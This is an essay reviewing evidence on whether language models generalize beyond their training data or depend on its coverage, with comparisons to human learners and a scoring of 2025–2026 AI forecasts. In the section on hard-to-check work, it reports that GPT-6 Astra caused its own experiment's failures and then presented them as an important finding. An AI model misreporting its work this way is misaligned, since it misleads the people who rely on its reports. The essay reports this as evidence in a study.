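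The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls the underlying mistake anthropofabulation, which means judging animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human thought. People tend to imagine that they reason from principles, independently of habit and circumstance, although a great deal of psychology suggests otherwise. For example, some critics say that real learning requires the ability to justify what one has learned from formal definitions. Buckner points out that by this standard, children don't really learn to walk or talk.

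In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), the neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein go further and argue that brains also work largely by interpolation. One could predict the tides in a harbor by working out the physics, or by recording so many tides that every new one is close to a recorded one. The second method needs a great deal of data and storage but no understanding of the physics. Hasson and colleagues argue that brains, with their vast number of connections and constant stream of experience, mostly learn this way, which they call direct fit.

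"Direct Fit to Nature" accepts that direct fit works only within the range of experience, and presents it as a foundation for higher thought rather than a full account of it. The paper's argument also relies partly on the success of artificial neural networks, so using it as independent evidence that those networks learn as people do would be somewhat circular.

The objection works against anyone who treats retrieval and understanding as opposites, but less well against Kambhampati. In his version of the coverage view, retrieval makes a test uninformative whether a person or a model takes it. A master who remembers the solution to a chess problem hasn't shown that they can work it out, and the same is true of the job candidate in his example who remembers the answer to an interview question about manhole covers.

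### What a fair comparison requires

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone proposes a way to hold people and machines to the same standard. He distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it does on a particular occasion (its performance). For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently know that unsupported things fall and just have poor control of their hands. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

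Firestone draws three rules from experiments with networks that classify images.

| Rule | What researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Give machines human limits | Altered pictures to fool networks that saw them through a model of the human retina | A cat altered to look like a dog to the networks also looked like a dog to people at a glance |
| Give people machine limits | Asked people to label meaningless patterns using only the labels a network could choose | People tended to pick the network's answers, such as "crossword puzzle" |
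| Fit the task to each | Cropped pictures to the smallest recognizable patch, separately for people and networks | Networks now showed the same sudden failure on smaller patches as people |

In each case, a difference that had seemed deep depended partly on the test. Differences in memory similarly affected scores in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

A fair comparison can also confirm a difference between people and machines. Firestone describes nine image networks that learned to tell whether one shape was inside another but performed at or barely above chance at telling whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. None of the three rules explained the gap. Those were old image networks, but Lewis and Mitchell confirmed a difference in the same way with GPT-4, whose performance dropped more than people's when the alphabet was unfamiliar.

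### Learning from less data

A common reply to the double-standard objection is that people need far less data. Someone who heard speech every waking minute for 20 years, at 150 words a minute, would hear about a billion words. Olmo 3's pretraining used over 4,000 times as many. If people reach similar skills with so much less data, they must learn more from each example, and fewer of the situations they handle can resemble ones they have met before.

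Buckner replies that critics undercount human experience. A baby who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees it from thousands of angles, and the brain replays experiences during sleep, sometimes in new combinations. He thinks those ten minutes could count as tens of thousands of training examples instead of one. People can learn to draw an unfamiliar written character from a single example, but only after years of practice with other characters.

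The count also depends on whether it includes examples the learner generated itself. According to Buckner, AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. But AlphaGo learned from about 160,000 human games, only a little over three times Lee's maximum. If replay during sleep counts as human training data, it is hard to say why self-play should count as data that AlphaGo needed from outside.

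Buckner's argument narrows the gap less for language than for vision and games. Looking at a toy from many angles may help a child understand the words it has heard, but it doesn't add to them. If the brain gets thousands of useful examples out of one experience, it is also learning more from less data.

In a November 2025 interview, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever imagined two students who take up competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorizes every technique. The other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career. He said that models are like the first student, only more so, and he thinks this helps explain why they can score so well on tests and still make basic mistakes in ordinary work.

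The comparison is an illustration rather than evidence, and both students are human, but it weakens the appeal to chess. Simon and Chase estimated that mastery takes about 10,000 hours of practice, so a chess master resembles Sutskever's first student. Gobet and Simon report that masters have shown no general advantage outside chess, and that in a 1927 study they did better than other people only on tests that used chess material. Spiesberger and colleagues would call gains this narrow shallow generalization if they found them in a model. Chess masters therefore show that expertise can rest on stored patterns, but they are a poor example of how widely people can generalize.

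### Two claims about people and models

Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize reply that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in the way that models' reasoning is. The tumor problem counts against a strong version of this claim, since 8% of students solved it without the story and 92% solved it with the story and a hint. But people may still need less knowledge than models do, or knowledge that is less similar to the problem.

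The other reply is that experts also search and reason. De Groot's masters considered about as many moves as weaker players, so they weren't simply recalling the answer. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* argues that templates help players look ahead, for example by letting them search through familiar types of position as well as individual moves. Search was a good reason to distinguish masters from GPT-4 when the model had to answer immediately, but it is a weaker reason now that reasoning models try out ideas and check them before answering.

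Neither reply successfully defends the claim that retrieval rules out understanding. But someone who rejects that claim can still think that people generalize much better than models. Buckner says he isn't trying to prove that networks resemble human minds, and he leaves open whether networks can transfer what they learn to very different tasks or combine ideas in new ways.

Direct comparisons of how well people and models generalize have given mixed results. GPT-4 did worse than people with unfamiliar alphabets, but GPT-4.1 translated Kanuri about as well as a linguist, and GPT-6 Astra could finish the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people. However, nobody measured the lifetime of experience that people brought to these studies, and developers haven't published the models' training data. Researchers can't tell from the scores who generalized further unless they also know how close each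 test was to what the person had practiced or the model had been trained on.

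## What the ten cases show together, and what could refute either view

The ten cases tested different levels of coverage, so results that seem to conflict are often compatible. Few people wrote down predictions beforehand, so the table lists what each view implies.

| Case | Level of coverage at issue | Coverage view predicts | Generalization view predicts | What researchers found | Still disputed |
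|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed planning puzzles | Task and procedure | Renaming ruins scores | Renaming matters little | GPT-4 solved almost none; Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer | Whether newer models practiced on disguised puzzles |
| Equal practice for 56 models | Task | Newer models lose their lead | Some lead remains | The lead mostly disappeared | What the better models had learned in general |
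| Search of Olmo 3's data | Reworded item and procedure | Duplicates are common and raise scores | Gains reach related tests | Duplicates were common; gains mostly stayed within a benchmark, except in Python | How much of Olmo 3's own scores they explain |
| Retraining without relevant data | Near-copies, styles, subjects | Ability collapses | Other data fills the gap | CLIP coped without near-copies but not without drawings | Whether the largest models would lose as much |
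| Tracing answers to documents | Item and procedure | Influential documents contain answers | They show methods | Often answers for facts, methods for arithmetic | Whether applying a documented method is retrieval |
| Storage capacity | Item | Models have room for what they recall | Models must compress data into rules | No room for all the data, but room for millions of templates | Which of the two models store |
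| Kalamang and new alphabets | Task, with unfamiliar content | New content causes failure | Models learn it from the prompt | Translation worked, mainly from examples; GPT-4 trailed people on new alphabets | Whether side demands caused the failures |
| ARC-AGI | Format and component skills | Each new format lowers scores until developers prepare | Ability carries over | Below 1% on new games in March 2026, up to 100% by November | How much models practiced on similar games |
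| Open mathematical problems | Component skills and parts of the procedure | Models only reuse known techniques | Models can find new proofs | New proofs, mostly from known techniques | Whether any contains a deep new idea |
| Chess masters | Patterns stored by people | People rely on patterns less than models do | People rely on them too | Masters know perhaps 50,000 patterns | Whether people generalize further than models |

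### What the cases have in common

Word-for-word recall explains little of what models can do. Models are too small to store more than a small fraction of their training data, and none could have copied the new mathematical proofs from the web. The tracing results suggest that recall matters more for facts. *Too Big to Think* (2025) cites similar evidence that memorization helps with tasks that need knowledge, while generalization helps with tasks that need reasoning.

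Training on the kind of task being tested explains much more, especially the differences between models. The newer models' lead nearly disappeared when all the models were trained equally on the task, and CLIP did much worse on drawings when its training data included none. But this kind of training also helped with new items of the same kind, so these results don't show that models can only repeat their training examples.

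Most of the successes were on tasks whose procedure probably appeared somewhere in the training data, if only in another setting. There is less evidence that models can assemble a procedure from component skills alone. Small transformers that had learned four waves separately couldn't add them together until their training included a sum. The mathematical proofs are the best evidence that models can do this, although the literature contained parts of the procedure.

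The evidence for the two views also comes from different kinds of models. Much of the support for the coverage view comes from small or old models, because researchers can search or change the training data of some of them. The best evidence for generalization comes from the newest commercial models, whose training data is secret. Larger models may generalize better, or they may have trained on more examples similar to the tests, which outsiders can't check.

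### How each view can avoid refutation

No test can refute the coverage view if its defender can change what counts as in-distribution after seeing each result. Suppose a model solves a problem, and the defender says it saw that problem in training. If the model also solves a newly written problem, the defender can say it saw a reworded version. If a search finds none, the defender can say the model stored a template, and if no template fits, that the data at least contained the component skills. Almost any solution consists of steps that appear somewhere on the web, so no success could then count against the view. A failure couldn't either, because the defender can say the problem was outside the training distribution.

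A programmer who commented on *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* objected that if the training distribution includes everything that anyone could form by recombining existing texts, it is unclear what lies outside it. The programmer argued that blaming a failure on leaving the distribution "explains nothing unless the failures can be predicted in advance." *Against LLM Reductionism* similarly complains that different people use the phrase "just pattern matching" to mean different things.

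In its final, weakest form, the coverage view is only that the training data contained the component skills. This is also compatible with the generalization view, because the model would still have had to combine those skills itself, which is what defenders of the generalization view say models can do.

They can also defend their view by blaming each failure on something incidental, such as the model being unable to count letters, the harness discarding its notes, or the model having to read a picture as rows of numbers. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between Tsvi and Abram, includes a good example. Abram found that models explained textbook category theory well but made basic mistakes on slightly unusual questions, and that their proofs of new theorems often assumed what they were meant to prove. He suspected that the bad proofs came mainly from training models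 to satisfy requests instead of admitting uncertainty. He also suggested that larger models or better training might fix failures to generalize, though he considered the possibility that models can only interpolate.

An audience member at an earlier live debate compared this to whack-a-mole. If every shortcoming gets its own explanation and its own fix, we should expect more shortcomings that nobody has named yet. Abram replied that developers can keep trying until they fix them all. That may be a good reply about where AI is heading, but it doesn't tell us how well a particular model generalizes.

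Some of these excuses are correct, and researchers can often check them by removing the supposed obstacle. Explaining the renamed terms helped GPT-4 only a little, so unfamiliar names were not its only problem. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher with a harness that kept its reasoning between moves, so poor memory was probably a large part of its problem. An excuse is worth taking seriously if its defender says in advance how much the score should rise once the obstacle is gone.

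### The argument that coverage and generalization are inseparable

A child who practices hundreds of subtractions learns a procedure that works on others. On this argument, it makes no sense to ask whether a model succeeds because of its data or because it generalizes, since any learner acquires a general procedure by learning from broad data. For example, the web pages that taught Cohere's models to calculate slopes both put such problems in the training data and gave the models a general procedure for solving them.

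Even memorization may help models generalize. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes research arguing that learners have to memorize to generalize when many kinds of example are rare. If a learner has seen only one example of some kind, remembering it may be the only way to handle the next. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports an experiment in which models memorized data by rote, were then trained on its meaning, and could afterwards generalize from what they had memorized.

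I think the argument succeeds against anyone who treats coverage and generalization as competing causes.

A model's ability to go beyond its training data can still be measured. It is separate from how much the model has seen, even if seeing more helps to produce it. Reizinger and colleagues' two models had the same error on ordinary test strings but behaved very differently on unusual ones.

Shashwat Goel, who blogs as shash42, proposes to measure the second directly. He treats generalization as a spectrum of how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. He adds that the answer depends on how heavily training optimized the model for similar tasks. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* likewise treats generality as a matter of degree, and suggests not counting failures on tasks that are also out-of-distribution for people, such as playing seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe in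 one's head.

This turns much of the dispute into a measurable question. Researchers need a way to measure how far a test item is from the training data, but they don't have to decide whether it falls inside or outside the training distribution, a boundary that *OODBench* (2026) calls ill-defined for models trained on web images and text.

### Choosing a measure of distance

The obvious measures of how close training data is to a test don't reliably predict how much the data raises scores. *Support or Magnitude?* (2026) compared several methods of selecting training data and found that those choosing texts closer in meaning to a benchmark didn't consistently raise its score more, although there were only 15 comparisons per benchmark.

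Another candidate is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model. If the model gives each token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 versions of each of 300 problems by changing details such as names and numbers. When they compared problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got wrong with problems it got right, the ones it got wrong had the higher perplexity only 49% to 54% of the time, about what we would expect by chance.

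A different measure did much better, at 74% to 80%. It compared the model's written solution with its correct solutions to other versions of the same problem. But researchers can calculate it only after the model has answered, and it partly measures the mistake itself, so it can't serve as a distance fixed in advance.

The choice of measure can also determine which view seems right. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, models trained to find shortest paths on maps did well on maps they had never seen but consistently failed on longer paths. Their accuracy would support the generalization view if plotted against how unfamiliar the map was, but the coverage view if plotted against path length.

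### A test that either view could fail

For a fair test, both sides have to agree on the level of coverage, the distance measure and the test items before anyone sees the results. Wang and colleagues define an item as out-of-distribution for a training stage if its probability under that stage's data falls below a threshold. Someone who picks the threshold after seeing the failures can make this definition fit almost any result.

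In their testable forms, the coverage view predicts that accuracy falls steeply as problems get further from their closest match in the training data, even when the problems are equally difficult, while the generalization view predicts that accuracy stays nearly level.

The following example is invented. Researchers search all of a model's training data for matches to 2,000 new word problems, then sort the problems into four groups of 500 by the closest match they find for each. People solve about 95% of the problems in every group.

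| Closest match in the training data | Coverage view predicts | Generalization view predicts | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reworded version of the problem | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| A different word problem with the same procedure | 75% | 93% | 92% |
| The same procedure in another kind of text, such as a stock-keeping script | 45% | 91% | 86% |
| Component skills only | 15% | 88% | 40% |

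With 500 problems per group, chance would rarely move a score by more than four or five points. So the coverage view would be wrong about the middle two groups, and the generalization view would be wrong about the last. This model could apply a procedure in new settings but usually couldn't assemble one. Defenders of the coverage view couldn't reply that the procedure had been in the data, because they had predicted a score of 45% on those problems.

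Procedures that are rare on the web might also be harder for some other reason. To check, the researchers could retrain the model with added examples of half the procedures in the last group. If missing coverage caused the low score, accuracy should rise mainly on that half.

### How close researchers have come

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, came close to drawing such a curve. They contrasted a hypothetical robust model, whose line stays flat, with a brittle one, whose line falls. They used typos, odd word order or translation to make true and false statements less familiar, and measured the distance by perplexity. Then they tested how well they could still separate the true statements from the false ones, using either ten models' internal activity or the probabilities the models gave to "true" and "false".

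In every family of models, the ability to separate truth from falsehood fell when the wording changed, even on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. This supports the coverage view at the level of wording. However, knowledge of topics that were more common in the training data was not more robust, which a simple coverage view wouldn't predict. Separating truth from falsehood also isn't the same as accuracy on a task.

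Perplexity was useful here but not in Mondorf and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because typos and translation change a text much more than new names and numbers do.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, controlled distance from the training data more strictly by training models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out each step.

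The models got 100% right on combinations they had practiced, but only 0.01% on new combinations of familiar operations. Adding examples of the new combination, about 0.015% of the training data, was enough for them to learn it quickly. The coverage view predicts this steep fall from practiced to new combinations, but the models had practiced at most a few combinations of two operations, and the experiments with functions on a sphere suggest that models trained on so few examples of a kind tend to memorize them.

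Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on how badly a model can do:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + sampling error

Here B is the largest possible error on one item, and Δ is the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 to 1. The formula allows accuracy to fall with distance but doesn't require it to. If the two distributions have no items in common, Δ is 1 however similar the items are, and the limit is at least twice the largest possible error, so it rules out nothing.

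*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested image models and people on six kinds of distortion designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale data. The distortions were difficult for models such as GPT-4o, but the best models matched or beat the best people. This favors the generalization view, provided the distortions were as new as intended.

### Which tests need open training data

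Researchers need the training data to find the closest match to a test item, trace an answer to its sources, or remove material and retrain. They don't need it to compare models with people, change the names in a puzzle, or swap the harness. Fine-tuning models on equal practice requires access to the parameters but not the original data.

Perplexity can partly substitute for access to secret training data. Haller and colleagues checked it against the open training data of the OLMo models and found that it closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences appeared there. Zhao and colleagues instead fine-tuned existing Llama and Qwen models on their artificial letter tasks, and got results similar to those from models trained from scratch. But this approach measures distance only from the fine-tuning data, so it gives little information about how far an ordinary exam question is from everything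 else the model was trained on.

Spiesberger and colleagues say that no one has yet run the full test, which is to evaluate a language model after verifying, on an open training set, that the training and test data are strictly separate. They tried several published filters on the duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

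## What each view predicted about AI progress, and what happened

Nobody has run the full test, but the two views also imply different patterns of AI progress, and we can now score the dated forecasts that several people published in 2025. Models improved at mathematics and programming much faster than most forecasters expected. This refutes some predictions from defenders of the coverage view, although progress has been fastest where that view implies it should be.

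### Two patterns of progress

On the coverage view, a model needs suitable training material for each kind of task, so progress should follow developers' spending on data and practice environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring). Models should stay better at some tasks than others, since developers have to choose which to cover first. Progress should stall where software can't check the results, because people would have to write or grade the practice material by hand. The hundredth skill should cost about as much to add as the tenth.

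If the generalization view is right, gains should spread to tasks nobody trained for, including work that is hard to check. New skills should also take less and less training to add, because a model that can already interpret contracts and do arithmetic needs less training to handle insurance.

In their 2025 debate, Tsvi and Abram also discussed intermediate outcomes. Tsvi argued that models depend on data from people, so progress could stop within the human range. Abram thought that practice with automatic scoring could raise that limit, and that some of the reasoning habits it rewards would carry over to other tasks. An audience member had suggested that models might reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. Such a model could beat human experts on many questions without the kind of creativity that Tsvi thinks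 models lack.

### A skeptic's forecasts from March 2025

Thane Ruthenis made one of the most detailed forecasts from the coverage side in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). Ruthenis argued that models can solve problems whose solutions are in their training data, along with very similar problems, and that they seem more general only because people have a poor idea of what the data contains.

| Ruthenis's forecast | What had happened by late 2026 | Result |
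|---|---|---|
| Models will probably beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025 | They scored 40% by then and 94% by September 2026 | Right, but too early |
| Longer reasoning probably won't lead to AI solving mathematics | AI proved dozens of well-known conjectures | Mostly wrong |
| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will prove misleading | True of GPT-5's Erdős "solutions" in 2025, but not of the 2026 proofs | Wrong in mathematics |
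| Software agents break down once a project gets complex, and larger template stores won't help much | By April 2026, models could finish tasks that take people three hours 80% of the time | Probably wrong |
| Returns from pretraining will diminish steeply | OpenAI's models got better at predicting text faster than before | Probably wrong |
| Practice on checkable problems won't carry over to other fields | Models also improved at work that is hard to check | Disputed |
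| AI will be a useful tool but replace few workers | No large effect on employment | Right so far |

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. Ruthenis expected models to beat it soon because it's "not that difficult", so the high scores are consistent with this version of the coverage view. The proofs of open problems count against it. Ruthenis had allowed for this, writing that if AI solved mathematics, that might invalidate the other predictions.

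Ruthenis doubted that AI would make breakthroughs even where software can check the answers, and the proofs are strong evidence against that. A defender could still say that AI hasn't solved mathematics yet, since OpenAI's model failed on most of the open problems it tried. The philosopher Toby Ord also says there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or find new fields of mathematics.

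The evidence on software agents comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model can complete at a set success rate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models reached three-hour tasks at an 80% success rate in April 2026. Ruthenis had objected that METR's tasks were much tidier than real work. That objection may still apply, but it can't easily explain why models can do longer tasks than before.

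The forecast about pretraining is harder to score. OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predicted text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the models' log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Returns therefore showed no sign of diminishing. However, Ruthenis had expected prediction to keep improving and doubted that this would make models more useful. Training on more code of the same kind could also lower the error, even if none of the test text was copied into the training data.

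### Why most forecasts were too slow

Ruthenis was one of many who underestimated AI progress. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

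Todd's own forecasts from August 2025 were more optimistic than most, but some were still far too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
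| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and AI developers have concentrated their training. Forecasts about the wider economy were much closer. The coverage view predicts this pattern, but anyone who expects businesses to take years to adopt a new technology, whatever it can do, would predict it too.

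In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI did it in September 2026. Todd had given this only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having really new insights.

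That reason is close to the coverage view, and it predicted progress in mathematics poorly. Models proved open conjectures within a year of doing well on FrontierMath. This fits the generalization view, though "deductive closure" also predicts it, since most of the proofs combine known techniques.

Todd also made the simpler mistake, he says, of not fully taking into account that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a benchmark score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Part of what surprised him was therefore ordinary progress reaching the steep part of the curve.

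### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to argue that AI labs have to build skills into models one by one, because models can't pick them up on the job as people do. If so, a model that could automate office work would need separate training for thousands of small tasks. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and results in mathematics were an important reason. Two years earlier, he had asked Anthropic's chief executive why models with so much knowledge didn't connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries. By autumn 2026 they were doing this in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research resembles the kind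 of mathematics they do best, because researchers can quickly test whether a change improves a model, and many improvements come from persistence and combining known ideas.

He also cites evidence that this has begun. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Patel still considers today's models narrow. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He now thinks a narrow system is enough for very fast progress, because one that is good at AI research could invent better ways for models to learn. Someone can therefore accept much of the coverage view and still expect such progress, so short timelines aren't evidence that a forecaster believes current models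 generalize well.

Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the work is in first defining progress and building the data and environments to measure it. Patel replies that general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. He adds that machine learning researchers have made most of the improvements to public pretraining data without expertise in other fields, by finding better ways to filter and generate text. His reply is stronger for pretraining than for a job like video editing, where it's hard to define a good result without asking an editor.

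### Work that is hard to check

Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and that every piece of work would still have needed revision.

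The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. The coverage view predicts weakness at this sort of judgment because no simple program can score it.

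The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard, including the two that led Epoch's index of many benchmarks, so high benchmark scores didn't guarantee acceptable work. But Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, so its tests left out at least one task that models could do.

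The Remote Labor Index, a larger test, does show improvement. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and graphic design, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%. Better harnesses may account for part of the rise.

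These results count against the prediction that progress would stall where software can't check the answers. Progress there may only be slower, and a defender of the coverage view could attribute it to the experts whom companies also pay to write examples and grade answers in those fields. But Ruthenis made the stronger claim that practice on checkable problems would bring at most a fixed improvement elsewhere. Continued gains over several generations of models would refute that claim unless other training produced them.

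### Uneven abilities

Models also remain uneven, as the coverage view predicts. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds that a leading model's remaining gaps are no longer mainly simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. He says the model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

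Developers' priorities may explain some of the unevenness. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Different training data could produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the models.

### Why fast progress fits both views

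As models improved, developers also widened the coverage of their training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model designs. They trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data helped as much as 12 times the compute, and better model designs helped as much as 3.7 times the compute.

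The experiment supports the coverage view's claim that progress follows data, but it has limits. Some newer datasets use software to select text expected to raise a model's performance, so part of the gain may come from training on the test task. Patel and Han also point out that better designs helped mostly by making much larger models possible, an effect that can't be seen in small models, and that careful data selection may matter less for large ones.

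A model's capabilities also depend on its training after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Patel notes that developers first worked out how to build reasoning models using school mathematics and simple programming, and that the models are now useful in many fields. Developers have since trained them on tasks in other fields too, so their wider usefulness may not all come from generalization.

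Progress on games is similarly ambiguous. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The models may have become better at planning in general, or they may have been trained on similar games.

There is little public evidence on whether new skills are getting cheaper to add. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, says that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. That is the price of using skills a model already has, which could fall even if each new skill cost as much to teach as the last. The experiment in which a model quickly caught up on the programming language Rust suggests that broad knowledge makes new skills cheaper to add, but companies don't publish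 what they spend on each one.

### Observations that would decide between the views

The most useful test would measure how far gains transfer to a field with no targeted data. A developer could give one of two copies of a model extra training in mathematics and programming, then have professionals judge both copies' work in architecture and video editing without knowing which was which. The generalization view predicts a clear lead for the copy with extra training, while the coverage view predicts almost no lead. The developer would have to keep architecture and video editing out of the extra training data and decide in advance how large a lead would count as clear.

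Developers could also publish how many practice examples a model needs to reach a professional standard in each new field. If that number kept falling across fields of similar difficulty, it would greatly weaken the claim that labs must add skills one by one. If it stayed level, that would be strong evidence against the generalization view, no matter how quickly total ability grew.

Patel also suggests testing how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, and how fast a model trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The second test would rule out recall of the theory, so success would be overwhelming evidence of generalization. Failure would show very little, because people didn't work the theory out until 1915, using mathematics and astronomical observations that nobody had in 1700.

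### Forecasts as of late 2026

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed their forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree mainly about whether AI systems that improve AI research could set off rapid, self-reinforcing progress without much more compute or new real-world data. Paul Christiano's estimate comes from *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

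| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Erdil | 10–20% chance of such an acceleration within three years; median date of 2040 for full automation |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of the same acceleration; full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Christiano | 1 in 3 chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow a government, if nobody slows development |

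These forecasts depend on much more than how well today's models generalize. But if every new skill needs its own real-world data, Erdil's slower forecast becomes more plausible, because faster research alone can't supply that data. Kokotajlo expects that once AI automates the research, models will fairly quickly stop needing so much data.

Erdil also expects that by next year, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online game store, and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Steam has far too many games for a developer to prepare a model for each one. If AI could beat them all, that would be good evidence against the idea that every game needs its own practice, though a developer could still prepare a model for most of the common types of game.
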